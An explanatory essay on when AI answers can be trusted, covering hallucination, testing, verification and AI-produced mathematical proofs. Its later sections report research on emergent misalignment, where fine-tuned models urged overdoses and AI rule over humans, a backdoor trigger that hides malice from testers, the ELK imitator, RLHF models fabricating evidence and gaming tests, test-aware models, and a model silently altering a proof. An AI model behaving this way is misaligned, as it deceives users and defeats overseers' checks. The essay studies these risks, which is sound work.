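Sometimes a person or company is responsible for what an AI system says. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to make "proxy assertions" on their behalf. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

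An airport departure board relays what someone at the airport knows, but much AI output relays nobody's knowledge. If an AI system wrongly says to take methotrexate for arthritis once a day, it may be giving advice that no human ever gave, since leaflets and textbooks say once a week. The same is true of a correct answer that a model composes from many documents, none of which contains it. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that only a moral agent can assert something, so nobody can hold a machine to account for the quality of what it tells people. They worry that using AI may hide the people who should answer for a claim, or lead others to blame people for claims they never made.

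### Standards that leave the question open

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, mostly at Google DeepMind, call an AI system an *epistemic agent* if it can pursue goals, such as finding something out, without constant human input, and if its actions affect the information available to others. They don't try to settle whether AI systems have beliefs. They set three requirements for an epistemic agent to be trustworthy.

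The first is competence. Experts should test a system in each specialised field before people use it widely. The tests should cover whether it can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. The system should also keep up with events, for example by revising its answers about the Catholic Church's views when it learns there is a new pope.

The demand for *falsifiability* is more unusual. A system should be able to list its evidence and the tools it used, show how it weighed conflicting sources, and state when its conclusion would no longer hold. For methotrexate, it could quote the leaflet and add that the weekly schedule is for arthritis, since cancer doctors use other schedules. The account must also describe how the system actually reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues concede that the reasoning today's models write out can be a plausible justification for an answer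 they had already reached.

Finally, they want good conduct, meaning truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and a readiness to revise beliefs. They judge this by the system's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it. Conduct is then one more thing to test, so honesty is closer to a property of an instrument than the word suggests. Falsifiability also helps, because a wrong answer is easy to expose when it cites a particular page. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, rightly add that a citation is not enough. The user must also be able to see whether the source supports the claim, and to challenge the answer if it doesn't.

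### Does plausibility replace evaluation?

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that nothing in this process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. For example, patients take most tablets daily, so "once a day" is a likely way to end a sentence about a tablet, even one that should be taken weekly. They call the result *Epistemia*, a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and readers feel they know something without having judged it. They expect the objection that models can now search and use tools, and reply that this makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

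That reply is too sweeping. If a system writes a program to add up a month's doses and runs it, the result depends on the arithmetic and not on how a sentence about doses usually ends. If the system first guessed a wrong total, the result will differ from the guess, and the system can correct it. That result is evidence, however the system composes the sentence reporting it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that outside mechanisms can constrain a model's output to match the facts. Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that compare several sources and backtrack when they find a conflict. They still don't consider these systems truth-seeking, because the systems pursue accuracy mainly to satisfy some external demand, such as a reward in training, but the woman can accept that if the dose is right.

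Some checks catch many more errors than others, though. Suppose a system gets four dosing questions in a hundred wrong. Looking up the manufacturer's leaflet each time might expose three of the four errors. If the system only rereads its own answers, it may rate a wrong "once a day" as plausible as before and miss all four. A search can also be a weaker check if it turns up a page that another chatbot wrote.

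Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim about readers is more convincing. A search engine used to give the woman a list of pages to compare, while a chatbot gives her one fluent answer. Even if the system has checked that answer carefully, she hasn't checked it herself, and she can't tell from the wording alone whether it was a guess.

### Who gave the wrong dose?

If the chatbot is an instrument, the woman relied on its testing, or on the testing she assumed it had gone through. Good results on questions like hers would have justified her trust, but a high overall score may not show that the chatbot does well on those questions. Suppose testers ask 1,000 dosing questions, 970 about drugs taken daily and 30 about drugs taken weekly. A chatbot that gets all the daily questions right and 20 of the weekly ones wrong will score 98%, although it is right about weekly drugs only a third of the time.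 A developer who advertised the 98% to patients would be at fault. If the developer had warned people not to use the chatbot for doses, more of the blame would fall on the woman, as it would if she had used a kitchen thermometer to check for a fever.

Cappelen and Dever can say that she trusted the chatbot itself, and that it was wrong in the way a pharmacist can be wrong. She would have been justified in trusting it if she had good evidence that it was knowledgeable and honest about medicines, and this could be true even though it failed her this time. But blaming the chatbot doesn't help her, because it has no licence to lose and no money to compensate her with.

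If a chatbot misreports a drug leaflet and tells a patient to take the drug every day, anyone who thinks a chatbot can only imitate or relay testimony will look for a person behind the advice. The leaflet was accurate, so its writers are not at fault. If her clinic had put the chatbot on its website to advise patients, the clinic would have spoken through it and would have to answer for the dose, as Air Canada had to answer for what its chatbot said about discounts. Her trust would then rest on the clinic's competence and on what it stood to lose. If she had used a general chatbot whose developer disclaimed all medical advice, there may be nobody who told her to take the drug every day, and so nobody whose word she could trust.

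These answers are partly compatible. Testing can give her a reason to believe the dose even if nobody is accountable for it, and a clinic can owe her compensation even if its chatbot passed every test. Accountability also affects testing, because a clinic that has to pay for wrong doses has a reason to test its chatbot on the weekly drugs before its patients ask about them.

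## What do an AI system's checked answers show about its unchecked ones?

A clinic that tests its chatbot on questions about drugs taken weekly still can't test every question a patient might ask. Its staff have to infer how good the unchecked answers are from the ones they checked. They would find this easier with a new pharmacist, because they know how people learn the job and what mistakes they tend to make. A language model learns differently and makes different mistakes, so the same inference can mislead them.

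### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these *hallucinations*, and Kalai and colleagues trace them to the two stages of model training.

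In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, it would learn to write some false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining that someone uses the model to sort true statements from false ones, in an equal mixture of the two. Leaving out some small corrections, they show that

rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of statements wrongly sorted

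Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones sorts about half of them wrongly. Nearly every birthday it writes will be false, because each person has 364 wrong dates that look as plausible as the right one.

The proof also gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample leaves out. A birdwatcher who saw many species only once this year has probably missed many others, and a text that mentions many birthdays only once probably leaves out many others.

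Such a model may still be well calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, argued that calibration does not prevent hallucination. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it is right to give each of the 365 dates the same probability. But if it then has to name one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

A model could say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and the second stage of training is supposed to teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will score 60 if it admits ignorance and about 70 if it guesses, but guessing will also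 produce about 30 false answers. Developers who want to top the rankings therefore have a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each test to state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" costs nothing. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to gain

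p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, so the guesser's score falls to 40 and the honest model keeps its 60. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The proof covers only models that have had no training after pretraining. The claim about tests is an argument about incentives, and developers may have other reasons to train a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

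Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes words in chunks of several letters. A model that spelled the word out first got it right. Models also repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, so a wrong answer is not always a guess, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. The cause of an error affects which other answers it casts doubt on. A wrong birthday casts doubt on the model's other answers about obscure facts, while a wrong letter count casts doubt mainly on its other answers about spelling.

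### How often current models are wrong

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer earns nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with correct answers to 68% of the questions and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable got more questions right, but the answers Carbon gave were right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable.

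Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not get right. The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, and the other figures imply about 69% for Fable. The Decoder reported 50% for Claude Opus 5, then the most capable model on Artificial Analysis's general index. That does not mean half of its answers were false, because the rate leaves out the questions it got right.

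Such a wide range suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis's net score rewards any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, but a patient asking about a dose needs far better odds, so the score is not enough to determine which policy is better for a given user.

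Admitting ignorance is also less precise than being calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's graphs for its older model GPT-4. The graphs show that after pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse after further training with rewards. Chatbot users seldom see any probabilities and have to judge by tone.

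The British charity Full Fact found that a chatbot's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact checkers put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many of the answers were accurate. But TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that several models correctly said on some days that England had last won a major football trophy in 2025, but said 2022 on others. In mid-September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that chatbots give right and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

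Error rates also depend heavily on the question. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that when five models wrote code, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases on a test of difficult conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, or 30% when it could search the web. Newer models may do better on that test, but anyone who had used the package figure to predict the conversation results would have badly underestimated the error rate.

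### Why one answer is a poor guide to another

A person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, because she had to learn it first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that this need not be true of a language model. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is strictly better, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three kinds of mathematics. If she divides her questions equally among them, a third of the answers will be wrong. If she sees that the first model can do only arithmetic and uses it for nothing else, she will get no wrong answers.

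Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments from people online to find out how they make inferences from one of a language model's answers to another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to prompt a change.

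They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It put the chance of a revision at 46% on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. They used its predictions in place of people's beliefs to test eight models. Each of the eight scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. GPT-4 scored highest for a user who would rely on an answer that was 50% likely to be right. For a user who needed to be 99% sure, wrong answers counted for much more, and GPT-4 scored lowest.

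That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 at the 99% level and the best model scored 0.392, so all eight were about equally bad. The test also relied on predicted beliefs, and the models are now old. The individual failures are more informative. Llama-2, a model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a simple sum wrong. It also correctly tracked which footballer was playing in which position, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. People who saw the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second right.

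Later work also finds that people judge AI systems as if they were human. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI system's. It cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for a language model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) adds that researchers have spent years learning how people's answers go wrong, and will need to develop different intuitions for language models.

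The most capable models may be becoming more predictable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from their answers in two domains and used them to predict the models' behaviour in a third. For the most capable models, these predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in their behaviour. The method worked much less well overall for less capable models. The predictions came from a statistical method, so they don't show that a user could predict a model's behaviour after one conversation. A model can also act consistently on false beliefs.

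Accuracy still varies between subjects. When Artificial Analysis compared models across six fields earlier in 2026, three companies each had the leading model in at least one field. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* describes a study that found half of five chatbots' answers to 50 medical questions "problematic". The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Someone who had checked only the answers about vaccines would have overestimated the accuracy of those about nutrition.

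### Punishing errors and deferring to reasons

People can also draw too strong a conclusion from an error. In five experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether to stake money on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The forecasts were about business students' performance or air travel in American states. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

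An error is a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but these participants needed to know which forecaster would make smaller errors. They may have thought a person would improve with practice while the model would not, but that could justify their choice only if they expected the person to overtake the model in the forecasts they were betting on. The effect also seems to depend on seeing the mistakes. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

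A chatbot's errors can be harder to see when it gives reasons. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and chatbots often show the user these steps or a summary. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that such displays encourage people to defer to a machine's judgment. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem to be thinking. If users also believe that machines are more objective and better informed than themselves, they may let the system's judgment replace their own. Lack and colleagues also warn of a "fallacy of composition", which is inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. For example, a hospital might assume that a system good at spotting pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general.

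The paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and most of its evidence comes from other kinds of explanation. In one study it cites, some clinicians who saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice about skin conditions, while experienced doctors resisted it better. Displayed steps can also help a user. When a model spells out D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K and counts the letters one by one, anyone who can spell can check the count. The danger is greatest when the user can follow the sentences but can't judge whether they are true, like a patient listening to two cardiologists argue.

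### When one fault spreads to everything

The old mandatory form of *falsus in uno* treated one lie as proof of a corrupt character. That rule would be far too strict for ordinary mistakes by language models, but researchers have found a case that resembles it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

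The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It argued that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, it gave malicious or dangerous answers about 6% of the time.

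*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another group, notes that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. Bad code alone therefore did not cause it. The harmful examples showed an assistant betraying someone who trusted it, and the model seems to have learned that character as well as the code. Judges similarly discount a witness for a deliberate lie but not for a mistake.

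Other narrow faults, including bad medical advice, have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama model on risky financial advice. The model's share of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 41%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%. A fault in one subject therefore made the model's statements on other subjects less trustworthy.

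*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises several later explanations. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, and training changes those numbers. Soligo and colleagues found that training on different narrow faults shifts them in nearly the same direction. Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the numbers that predicts the bad conduct and can be used to control it. Soligo and colleagues later argued that it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad at one thing only. On this view, a model that has read about many kinds of people can already imitate any of them, including villains, and training on bad examples makes it do so.

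A single villainous persona does not explain all of the misalignment. When the researchers who trained Llama on financial advice adjusted its internal numbers towards honesty, its honesty score rose to 79%, well above its starting level, but about 24% of its answers were still misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that harmful training causes more misalignment on some questions than on others, and that a model's internal state before the training partly predicts which ones.

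In these experiments, thousands of training examples gave a model a bad character. A user who finds one mistake has much weaker evidence of such a character. Suppose one model in 1,000 has it, and that such a model leaves a security hole in 80% of its programs, while an ordinary model does so by accident in 20%. Finding one hole then raises the chance that the model is bad from 0.1% to only about 0.4%. Suppose also that a bad model recommends an overdose to a bored user 20% of the time, and an ordinary one does so only once in 10,000. That answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from a bad model as from an ordinary one, so seeing it raises the chance that the model is bad from 0.1% to about 67%. One unprovoked malicious answer is therefore a good reason to distrust everything a model says, but an ordinary error is not.

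Finding no malicious answers is less informative. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The model also gave malicious answers to other questions, but only when they contained the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have found nothing wrong.

### A truthful reporter and a good imitator

Even without any such fault, an AI system that answers checked questions well may not answer unchecked ones well. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal calculations might register the theft, but its owners would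 still see a diamond on their screen.

The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on everything it knows. They train it on cases where they are confident of the truth, rewarding it when it agrees with them. The system could earn the full reward either by reporting what it knows or by working out what a person looking at the screen would believe and reporting that. The two methods give different answers only when the camera footage misleads everyone, which is when the owners most need the truth.

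A thousand correct answers therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the truthful reporter and the imitator, as a hundred predictable checks did between an honest source and a careful deceiver. But the imitator only has to have learned what earned the reward, and needs no wish to deceive. If the checkers are wrong about 5 of the 1,000 cases, the imitator will match their verdicts every time and the truthful reporter only 995 times, so training will favour the imitator.

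Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, such as rewarding the system for answering in the simplest way. This would work if reporting the truth were simpler than imitating a person, but it might not be, because the system's picture of the world could be hard to translate into human terms. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and they could think of a case where each one they described might fail. Those cases don't show how often real systems become imitators.

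### What training on approval does

Developers often train chatbots by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for those that rate well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to programming problems or to questions about long passages of text. After the training, the model convinced people more often that it was right, but it was no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

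Suppose a reader accepts 80% of right answers both before and after this training. If she accepted 40% of wrong answers before it, her acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 2. If she now accepts 64% of them, the ratio is only 1.25, so her approval is very weak evidence that an answer is right. Better checks during training should reduce the effect. The readers in the experiment had little time and could not look everything up, but many people who use chatbots are in the same position.

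### From easy questions to hard ones

People can check easy answers more reliably than hard ones, so it matters whether good behaviour on easy questions carries over to hard questions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues trained models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on harder ones, such as college science. The models improved by most, and sometimes all, of the amount they would have improved if trained on hard questions.

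OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns tried something closer to the diamond problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, mistakes included. On language tasks, GPT-4 became much more accurate than the weaker model, so it had not just learned to copy the mistakes. The results were poorer at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers also warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors.

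For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then fitted a simple statistical detector to the models' internal numbers, and it could often pick out the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. On questions harder than those used to fit the detector, the best method still recovered about three-quarters of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful cases.

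These results are encouraging because they suggest that a model's knowledge can extend beyond what its checkers verify, and that training on easy cases can bring it out. But in each experiment, the researchers could score the hard questions only because they knew the answers. The questions were hard for a schoolchild or a small model, and nobody can run the same test on questions that no human can answer. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a check than in ordinary use.

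### What a spot check supports

If a user picks 30 of a chatbot's answers at random and finds them all correct, she can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 10%, because a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong would pass such a check only about 4% of the time. To be as confident that the error rate is below 1%, she would need to check about 300 answers and find them all correct. Her result also applies only to questions like the ones she checked.

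A few checks are enough for well-known, settled facts. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that their training text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday, and a model that gets one such fact right will probably get the next one right. These checks provide little evidence about a model's accuracy on obscure facts, because a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will also get Einstein's birthday right.

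The user can learn more from obscure facts she knows, such as the year her village school opened. If a model sometimes responds "I don't know" to such questions, its other answers deserve more trust than those of a model that always gives a date. She can also ask the same question several times in separate conversations. If she gets three different dates, at least two of them are wrong. Some automatic methods also compare a model's answers with one another. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can repeat a misconception every time.

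Facts that change need a fresh check whenever they matter. In Full Fact's test, several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to some asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. A user who checked the £8.86 figure in May 2025 would have found it correct, but that check would not have justified trusting the same answer in July. Users can catch outdated figures by asking for the figure's date and looking at the official page.

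Checking that a chatbot's cited source exists is easier than checking that it supports the claim, but often less useful. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited faulty references 38.6% of the time without web search and 7% with it. The error rate for whether the source supported the claim fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

When a question is difficult even for experts, the value of a check depends on whether a wrong answer could have passed it. Suppose a hospital tests a system that looks for tumours on scans. A system that has only learned to say what radiologists would say will pass if the hospital compares its results with radiologists' opinions. If the hospital instead uses biopsies and what happened to the patients later, that system will fail wherever the radiologists were wrong. A good result on this second test would therefore be evidence that a system can find tumours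 that radiologists miss.

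## Which AI results can be confirmed without trusting the AI?

A biopsy can confirm that a system found a real tumour, however the system found it. Some answers are even easier to confirm, because they contain everything a user needs for the check. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051. If she tried dividing by each prime in turn, she would find a factor on her twenty-third attempt. If the chatbot answers 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot reasoned, guessed or copied, because a wrong pair would give a different product.

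The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number with a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors.

Closely related claims can be much harder to check. If a chatbot plans a delivery route of 480 km, the driver can confirm the length by adding up the distances, but the total doesn't show whether a shorter route exists.

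### Testing an answer with coin tosses

When a full check takes too much computation, a random one may be enough. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose an AI system claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick random test for such claims.

The user makes a list of zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry. She multiplies B by this list, then multiplies A by the result. She also multiplies C by the original list. (To multiply a matrix by a list, she multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the list and adds the products.) If C is right, the two results are the same.

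Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI system gives 51 instead of 50. If the coin tosses produce the list (0, 1), multiplying by B gives (6, 8), and multiplying that by A gives (22, 50). Multiplying the false product by (0, 1) gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. The list (1, 1) would also expose it, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) would not.

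A wrong matrix product of any size passes a round of this check at most half the time. Whatever the other coin tosses were, heads and tails for the column containing a wrong entry lead to different totals, and at most one of those totals can hide the error. After 20 rounds with fresh tosses, a wrong product has at most one chance in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of passing every time. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the ordinary method. The user must toss the coins after she has the answer, because a system with access to the tosses could construct a wrong product that passes.

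### Questioning a prover who knows more

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, studied what a checker with little computing power can verify by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, this checker questions a prover that it doesn't trust and that may have unlimited computing power.

Suppose a woman who can't tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If he does get all 20 right, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself. Robert Wood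 ran a similar test on the N-ray observers by turning the prism in the dark, and they failed it.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that such questioning can verify the answer to any mathematical question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a very large board.

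The method turns the prover's claim into claims about polynomials, which are formulas like 3x² + 2x + 7. Two different polynomials with no power higher than 100 agree at no more than 100 values of x. If the checker picks x at random from a million values, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the true one. Each answer leaves a smaller claim to test, until the checker can work out the last one herself.

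The theorem assumes a prover that can supply all these answers. An AI system might be able to solve a problem but not prove its solution this way, and most questions people ask chatbots are not mathematical.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians, who fill in small steps themselves. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language for writing proofs in full detail. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. The check is equally strict whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, even if the model made thousands of failed attempts first.

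A reader still has to trust Lean's kernel and the computer running it. She can reduce the risk of an error by also checking the proof with a second kernel written by other people. She also has to trust the axioms. Proofs in Lean normally rely on a few standard ones, but an author can add others, or write the word "sorry" to make Lean accept a step without proof. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so she can easily spot both.

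It is harder to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, so a statement that contains a subtraction may differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

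### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

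The Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem includes several statements, so it matters exactly which one has been proved. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D, in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. In November two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, claimed that a fluid can also reach infinite speed without an external force. Someone who hears only that AI has "solved Navier–Stokes" doesn't know which of these theorems Lean has checked.

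Lean's approval also applies only to the Lean proof, not to the paper published with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked a ChatGPT model to translate it into Lean, the model corrected the factors without saying so. Lean accepted the resulting valid proof, but the original was still wrong.

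Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician can therefore be confident in the theorem, but she needs to check any intermediate result from the paper herself before using it.

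### Proofs that nobody fully understands

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved half of another Clay problem, by showing that the equations of Yang–Mills theory have a sound mathematical basis. Physicists use these equations to describe three of the four known forces. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof secret while a committee of five outside physicists assessed the claim. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

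OpenAI chose the committee, but outsiders don't have to rely on its judgment as much as the public had to rely on Theranos. The committee published the code, which is about a million lines long, so other people can run it and read the theorem's statement for themselves. But they can't learn from the code alone why the theorem is true.

Alpöge has admitted a similar gap in his own understanding. On 20 November he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof exists as computer code, and he warned that his summary of Claude's parts of it "might make zero sense". James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

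Reports differ about how far others have checked the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. Both could be right if the specialists confirmed only that the code passes the computer check.

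### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November.

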